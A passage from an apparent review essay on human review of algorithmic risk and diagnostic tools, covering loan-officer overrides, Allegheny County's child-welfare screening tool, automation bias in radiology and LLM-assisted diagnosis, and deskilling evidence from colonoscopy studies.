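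Discretion made credit risk worse where suppliers were competing for the same customer. Those suppliers also received more orders afterwards, so they may have knowingly accepted a higher risk of late payment to win business. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, and an auditor using that measure alone would count these overrides as mistakes, even though a sales manager might count them as successes. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales made up for later losses.

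### A Chinese lender that brought its officers back

At a lender in Zhejiang province, China, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired experienced officers from other institutions and let them make the final decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and that competition was pushing the lender towards small businesses whose records revealed less about them.

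The software now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The lender randomly assigns the application to an officer, who interviews the borrower online for about half an hour and then decides. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each loan, they compared the profit under the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit under the software's terms. They did not compare results across the three periods.

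The officers did slightly better than the software, with an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under its recommendations. As a percentage of each loan, the gain averaged 0.209%, or about 2 yuan for every 1,000 lent. The officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it appears, because the officers' overrides mostly meant lending more, which is usually profitable as long as borrowers repay. The software had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the sample. The officers approved 27% more credit than it recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer periods. Loan size was the main source of the extra profit.

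Nearly all of these borrowers eventually repaid the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender pursues late payers through their relatives and business contacts, then through the courts. Defaults were so rare that Chen and colleagues could not test whether the officers' decisions affected the default rate. For their estimate, they assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the software's terms. They also assumed that if the lender had rejected the applications the software recommended rejecting, it would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate. The sample does not include a recession, which could produce the losses the software was meant to avoid.

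The study is more informative about when officers helped or did harm. The table below converts some of its results into percentages of the amount lent. Each figure compares the officers' contribution on loans with a given feature with their contribution on other loans.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention relatives willing to support the borrower | +0.46 |
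| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| Officer approved it during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it close to a national holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same hometown | −1.00 |

The positive entries describe what economists call soft information, facts that are hard to record as numbers. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Such notes could record useful discoveries, but an officer who had already decided to approve a generous loan might also write more to justify it.

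Officers from the same town as a borrower contributed less, even though they might be expected to know more about them. The loss was about five times the average gain from having an officer at all. Applications were assigned at random, so these officers are unlikely to have picked unusual cases. Targets also did harm, because officers who were behind made less profitable changes. The lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

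Chen and colleagues also found that officers contributed less when a borrower already had loans elsewhere, or when the officers asked to see documents that the software had already processed. They interpret both as signs of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a tool's advice even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgment. The document requests are a doubtful measure of this, since a careful officer might also want to check the accounts behind a surprising recommendation.

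On July 1, 2024, the lender began giving equal weight to officers' number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. Before then, it had not explicitly counted loan quality when evaluating them. After the change, information about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and the losses associated with hometown ties were no longer statistically detectable. But the losses linked to falling behind colleagues and to the two signs of algorithm aversion grew, and effects of fatigue appeared for the first time.

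A possible explanation is that officers who had to answer for bad loans examined each case more closely, which improved their use of what borrowers told them but also tired them and made them more inclined to trust themselves over the software. The new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes, because the lender also separated its loan-approval and sales departments at about the same time and no comparison group stayed under the old policy.

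### Reports of child neglect

Allegheny County has records from before and after it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, which allows a different comparison. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used reports from 2010 to 2020 to examine whether the gap between Black and white children changed. They looked at reports that staff could choose to investigate or close, which mostly allege neglect.

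Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Differences in measured risk explained only part of this gap, which was still six points among reports that would have received the same score. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap among reports with the same score narrowed by 3.1.

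The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or 48% of its earlier size. To check that this was not part of a wider trend, the researchers made a comparison with allegations of abuse that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The tool could not affect the decision to investigate those cases, and the comparison gave a similar result.

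Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the default was to investigate. Differences between individual screeners also shrank. A default can reduce disparities by making staff treat similar reports alike, even if their judgment doesn't improve. But Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer errors for both Black and white children. Staff closed fewer high-risk reports about children whom the county later removed, and investigated fewer low- and medium-risk reports that did not lead to removal.

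Those error rates use removal, not harm, as the test of who needed investigating, so fewer errors do not necessarily mean fewer children hurt.

The results compare screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not. They are evidence against critics' fear that the tool would widen the racial gap, but they do not show whether supervisors were right to reject 39% of the default investigations. Rittenhouse and colleagues regard a comparison with the tool acting alone as purely theoretical, because the county never designed it to work without people. They also note that screeners did not learn what happened to the families afterwards, whether or not anyone investigated, so a screener who wrongly closed a case could not learn from the mistake.

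A randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?* (2025), measured harm to children more directly. The researchers gave some child protection workers access to a risk score and compared the children's later hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced hospitalizations for injury. The main measure excluded visits in the first 30 days after a report, and the researchers also tried excluding the first 60 days, by which time most investigations had ended.

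The workers in this trial received only a score, with no default decision to accept or override. Rittenhouse and colleagues, summarising the findings, suggest that having the score freed workers to concentrate on other important details in the allegations. If so, the tool helped by changing what workers paid attention to, and their rate of agreement with it would be a poor measure of its value. This explanation is an inference, because the trial randomized access to the score, not workers' attention.

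The trial also found smaller racial disparities in families' contact with the agency, especially among low-risk children. The trial offers encouraging evidence about injuries but is a limited test of racial fairness, because only 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, compared with more than half of those in Allegheny County's reports.

### Doctors with information the software lacks

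Medicine has fewer studies that judge overrides by what later happened to patients. In an influential early experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they received contextual information about the patient that the AI system lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the contextual information improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not always improve them. Doctors can therefore have useful information that the software lacks and still gain little from working with it. Alur and colleagues' chest X-ray study suggested the same a year later.

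Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, has since called for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol made this proposal in an editorial described by RSNA (2025), the radiology society that publishes the journal it appeared in. The proposal is not a new trial result, but it fits the tentative finding in Vaccaro and colleagues' *AutoAnalysis* that dividing the work between people and AI gives better results.

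Research on medical guidelines, which resemble risk tools in recommending an action for a type of patient, is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and others, who found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But in 2022 Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

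Doctors can also overreact to a recent bad experience, much as the weaker bail judges did. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Manasvini Singh of doctors delivering babies. After complications in one delivery, whether vaginal or caesarean, a doctor was more likely to choose the other method for the next patient. These switches led to worse outcomes.

### Overriding a fair tool

Reviewers may also use an override to bring back a bias that the tool's designers removed. The European Commission experiment that the EDPS describes tested this possibility with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). These professionals followed fair recommendations no more often than unfair ones.

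In each of 12 rounds, participants chose between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed an arithmetic task and a game that tested whether they would repay money. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more. Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which used neither.

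Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either model instead of making their own choices, but few did. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. On average, participants with advice earned no more than those without it.

The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against both women and Italians. Human review therefore did not stop the biased model from influencing decisions, and it kept the fair model from removing nationality bias.

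Before choosing, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those preferences helped predict whom they chose, including when they rejected the fair model's advice. The preferences had about the same influence with the fair model, the generic model and no model. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that the fair model would increase that influence, because people might use a neutral recommendation as a baseline and adjust it more precisely towards their own prejudices.

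The override thus allowed existing prejudice to affect decisions but did not make it stronger. A bank would have to compare loan officers' overrides across groups as well as test its credit model for discrimination, because an officer can reject fair recommendations more often for one nationality than for another. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out to be right.

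## Automation bias and the detection of wrong scores

The recruiters and bank staff in the European Commission experiment did not follow good advice often enough. Reviewers can also follow bad advice too readily. This is automation bias if they had evidence that the tool was wrong.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner because software has labelled a normal heart tracing as atrial fibrillation. An omission error means failing to act because the tool gave no warning, as when a nurse misses signs that a patient is getting worse because the early-warning system has not raised an alert. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because a hospital's log of staff responses to alerts has no entry when there was no alert.

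### Justified reliance, anchoring and algorithm aversion

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant with a good score, a clean file and a steady job, and the applicant defaults a year later. If no evidence available to the officer pointed to the default, relying on the score was reasonable. If the file had contained a notice that the applicant's employer was closing, and the officer hadn't read it, relying on the score would have been automation bias. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what evidence the reviewer had.

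Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, whether or not a tool produced the number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates it from automation bias in an experiment where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. The important question was whether the share was above or below 25%. An expert who moves from 40% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 20% may be anchored, but still puts the sample above the threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, and the study counts only those 38 as automation bias.

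Algorithm aversion, which the Chinese lender's officers may have shown, is the opposite of automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, trace it to lacking control over the tool, lacking insight into how it works, and seeing it fail. They cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoided an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, but would use an imperfect one if they could adjust its output even slightly.

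### Attention and rare errors

Reviewers have limited attention and little reason to use it checking a reliable tool. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who work with automated systems. People monitored those systems poorly when other tasks competed for their attention, a lapse known as complacency, and simple practice did not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar lapses. This bias affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and they conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

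The problem grows as errors become rarer. Suppose a full check takes ten minutes. If the tool is wrong in one case in 20, the reviewer spends 200 minutes checking for each error. If it is wrong in one case in 200, that rises to 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours. Nearly every check confirms the tool's score, so the next one seems less worthwhile. A reviewer who has never seen the tool fail also has little idea what a failure looks like. Checking less as a tool improves can be a sensible use of time, but it makes the remaining errors more likely to go unnoticed.

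### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

Early in Allegheny County's use of its screening tool, a fault in the live system made some of the scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the true value was not zero, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history with child welfare services. The fault was discovered only later. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common, but that few organisations disclose them as the county did.

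The version of the tool then in use estimated the risks of another hotline report and of removal, and staff saw the highest score for any child. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", though staff could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data contain 11,802 referrals in which staff had a score and were free to choose whether to investigate. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some errors moved a family across the threshold for mandatory investigation.

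Staff investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even one more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, staff investigated families about as often as correctly scored families with the same displayed score, except in the highest range.

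Workers who followed the number blindly would have investigated all reports with the same displayed score at the same rate. These workers were clearly using something else, either the call itself or the county's records, which still held the correct values. They could do so without suspecting a fault, because a worker who reads in the records that an earlier investigation found neglect has a reason to send someone, whatever the score. Reviewers can apparently correct a tool's errors case by case without anyone learning that the tool is faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the software had displayed the facts behind each score.

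Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the override rate for correctly calculated ones must have been lower. This suggests that staff could tell the two groups apart to some extent, but they let more than half of the mistaken labels stand. Many of these families' correct scores were probably just below the cutoff, since most scoring errors were small, and a family that should have scored 17 may still merit a visit. Staff would also have investigated some of these families without any label, as they investigated about 45% of reports overall.

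"Mistaken" here means that the label disagreed with the corrected score. That score is also an imperfect forecast, so comparing a worker's decision with it can't establish whether the worker was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly checked this by looking at what happened after a social worker visited the family. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, but for 15% of the others. Staff had therefore picked out families whom the agency later thought needed help, though not necessarily children who would otherwise have come to harm.

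The recalculation may also have exaggerated the workers' skill because it used later versions of the records, which can change as a case develops, for example when the agency names a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations tended to add information that raised the corrected score, the investigation rate among under-scored families would be high partly because investigating them had raised their corrected scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such changes less likely than the false zeros to have affected the scores much.

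### Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can avoid an uncertain benchmark by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They had to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

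*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on brain scans. Nine readers each looked at 20 cases with and without AI, and in some cases the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The table gives the results of both experiments by reader experience. The brain-scan columns cover only the cases with a false AI finding, so a rating of "unremarkable" was correct.

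| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The very experienced mammogram readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the field according to Inside Precision Medicine, still gave the right category for fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The very experienced readers of brain scans showed no effect, but there were only three of them, so the result is weak evidence that experts are immune.

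The mammography figures do not measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost by using the system. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, but did not have the radiologists read any without suggestions. Part of the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% comes from correct suggestions that helped, and the radiologists would also have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms on their own.

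In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI as a baseline. Six weeks later, the same readers read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the system got wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. This is a clear example of omission error, because the readers still had the whole image and the system had only failed to mark the cancers.

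Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on a point slightly less often when they looked at the missed cancers, 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47. This fits the idea that attention shifts away from whatever the tool has not marked, but a drop of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large loss on its own.

Readers did better with AI, however, in the 14 cases where the system wrongly marked something harmless. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed as healthy, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of ten readers marked a false suspicion without AI but only two did so with it. The system had given its marks in that case scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

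Another explanation is that readers became more willing to call any scan normal in the second round, which would have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity. The study can't rule this out because no group read the cases twice without AI. The results also don't show that AI makes screening worse overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found a higher average AUC with AI than without it on 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. AI can improve readers' average performance and still make them worse at finding the cancers it misses.

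### Wrong advice from language models

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that language models' confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Two recent experiments show how doctors respond when a language model is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

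The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the harm occurred only in the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read its errors may have been larger. As in the mammography experiment, though, the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap is help that the second group never received.

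The result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training, at least for a course of this length. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show that the course was useless.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing any advice. They then saw an answer from a language model that searched medical literature and cited its sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice.

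| | Doctor thought a citation supported the advice | Doctor thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor first wrong, advice right: switched to the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor first right, advice wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors almost always resisted wrong advice when they saw no support for it, but usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues treat this as a safety risk, but much of the deference was reasonable. The model's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question's sources found at least one that supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A doctor who changes an answer because a source seems to support the model is following a good but fallible signal. That is closer to justified reliance than to automation bias, unless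 a more careful reading of the source would have exposed the mistake.

Causation could also run the other way. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and a doctor already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more generously. The researchers did remind participants at every rating to disregard whether they thought the answer was correct. The most worrying figure is also based on only 23 decisions.

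### From laboratory rates to working practice

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in ordinary use. The advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the 2023 study, 28 of 60 cases in the British one and three of six in the flawed half of the Pakistani trial. Frequent errors can make participants suspicious, so reviewers who see one error a month might catch a smaller share of them. But people may also check less carefully when no real patient depends on them. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead skilled clinicians, but they can't predict how often this will happen in ordinary use.

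Errors were much rarer in a randomized trial that *PulmoFoundation*'s developers ran on lung pathology.

 

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 32 readings (0.6%), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The 0.6% is low largely because the AI was seldom wrong. Pathologists harmfully adopted one in ten of the 120 wrong predictions, which is far better than the mammogram readers did. However, some of the 120 could not have counted as harm because the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

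*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Why some wrong scores are easier to catch

Allegheny County's staff and mammogram readers differed less in how they handled mistaken warnings than in how they handled omission errors. Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, and the very experienced radiologists gave the right category for 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. These rates measure different things, but neither group reliably corrected the errors. With omission errors, Allegheny's workers often investigated families whose scores were too low, while the British readers overlooked many cancers that they had found without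 AI.

Allegheny's workers could detect wrong scores partly because they had independent access to the evidence. They heard about the allegation and could open the county's records, where the facts missing from the score were still correct. If the records themselves had been wrong, the workers would have read the same false information that went into the score.

Access can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists also had the complete image. The errors differed in how visible they were. A worker could read about an earlier investigation in plain words, whereas a cancer may be a faint shadow that even a specialist can miss. That difference may also explain why staff rarely noticed inflated scores. A false zero often hides a warning sign that gives the worker who finds it a reason to act, but no single line in a file shows that a family's score is four points too high.

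Displaying more information does not always make errors more visible. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have convinced workers that they didn't need to open the original records. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which a deliberately biased imaging model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also displayed explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

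Workload has a less consistent effect than the attention theory suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned right answers for wrong AI advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although their estimates were less accurate under it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both omission and commission errors, but no effect from interruptions or more complex tasks. Time probably matters most when checking means opening another source, as it did in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers there had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

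People's trust in software may also depend on whether it makes a diagnosis or a forecast. A diagnosis concerns something that is already true, and reviewers may believe that software can detect it better than they can, whereas even the best forecast of what people will do is often wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias comes from diagnosis and from monitoring machines such as aircraft, while most research on algorithm aversion comes from forecasts. People who predict behaviour may therefore be more inclined to trust themselves. But they have more trouble recognising a wrong score, because nothing in the file can establish what a family or defendant will do next.

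### Judges and the limits of reassuring evidence

Bail and sentencing decisions are forecasts in this sense, and the evidence from courts so far fits the pattern. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools or treat them as mental shortcuts. Judges often override the tools, the Dane County trial found no measurable change in errors, and the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool faded over time. In a laboratory study they cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

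Reviewers are unlikely to defer completely to these tools. In Dane County, seeing the tool's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points.

The same evidence can't rule out automation bias in a minority of cases. If the extra agreement in Dane County came entirely from judges changing their decisions to match the tool, they changed 56 decisions in every 1,000. If the total number of errors also stayed the same, 28 of those changes replaced a right decision with a wrong one, and the other 28 were corrections that offset the new errors. The trial cannot show whether the judges who made the wrong changes had evidence against the tool's advice, so it cannot distinguish bias from reasonable reliance. Frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias either, because a judge who rejects good advice about one defendant can still accept bad advice about another.

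A 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl comes closer to a direct test. It examined Maryland cases in which people had made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the recommended sentence. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the same study as evidence of anchoring. The recommendations came from a worksheet rather than a predictive model.

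Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They did not search the literature systematically, the only randomized field trial tested one tool in one county, and the other good studies cover a few tools, nearly all in the United States. They also call for research that follows judges over longer periods. Most tools in use are simple, moderately accurate points systems, which judges have had some reason to doubt. How judges would treat a tool that had been right for years remains unknown.

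## Loss of skill among reviewers

Allegheny County's call screeners may have corrected wrong scores partly because many of them had learned the job before the county introduced the tool. Deskilling can remove that advantage. For example, a radiologist who once found faint tumours unaided may lose the ability after years of working with software that marks them, and one who trains with the software may never acquire it.

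A reviewer can also keep the skill but lose the confidence to act on it. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors changed 23 answers from right to wrong after seeing a language model's answer. More practice at diagnosis would not necessarily have helped them. An institution can tell the two problems apart by testing reviewers without the tool. Reviewers who do well alone but give up right answers when the tool disagrees lack confidence rather than skill. The experiment did not follow the doctors over time, so it can't show whether years with a tool make people more likely to defer to it.

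### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automated industry, *Ironies of Automation*, explains why a person who supervises a machine may become worse at taking over from it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People keep a skill by using it and seeing the results.
2. An automatic controller takes over the routine work, so the operator gets less practice.
3. The operator has to step in when the controller can't cope, which is often when the plant is behaving unusually.
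4. The operator therefore needs more skill than before automation, but has less.

Bainbridge also warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and that their successors would not have. Human oversight can therefore look more reliable in a tool's early years than it will be a generation later.

Risk tools differ in how much practice they take away from reviewers. A bail judge with a risk score still reads the file and decides every case, while a loan officer gets no practice on applications that software approves or declines alone. Practice without feedback may not preserve much skill, though, and bail judges seldom learn what happened to the people they released.

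### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems analyze the live video and highlight suspected growths on the screen.

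Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

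The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covered 19 doctors. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, though it rose for four of the doctors.

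The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. If the doctors did get worse, they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but the study was too small to show this reliably.

### Objections and replies

After AI was introduced, the date of a patient's colonoscopy determined whether it was used, but nothing comparable determined which patients came before the introduction and which came after. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the introduction to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, not the screening ones they had stopped doing. But the researchers had no data on how long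 doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out that doctors hurried.

The patients also changed. Budzyń and colleagues stress that more of the later patients were men (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and age was the stronger predictor. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. No adjustment could account for differences that the centres did not record, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

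The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a decline in the doctors' own skill offset the system's help. If so, earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. But detection would also have fallen, both with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

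Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The figures imply an average of about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, not counting the excluded early procedures or any screening. That seems too few to erase an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and also attributed it partly to overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). A doctor used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth might search less carefully on a day when it is off, but quickly return to searching carefully if it is removed permanently.

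Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent, degraded or misleading.

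In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also pointed to a similar loss of manual flying skill among airline pilots.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill remains after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly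 comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill.

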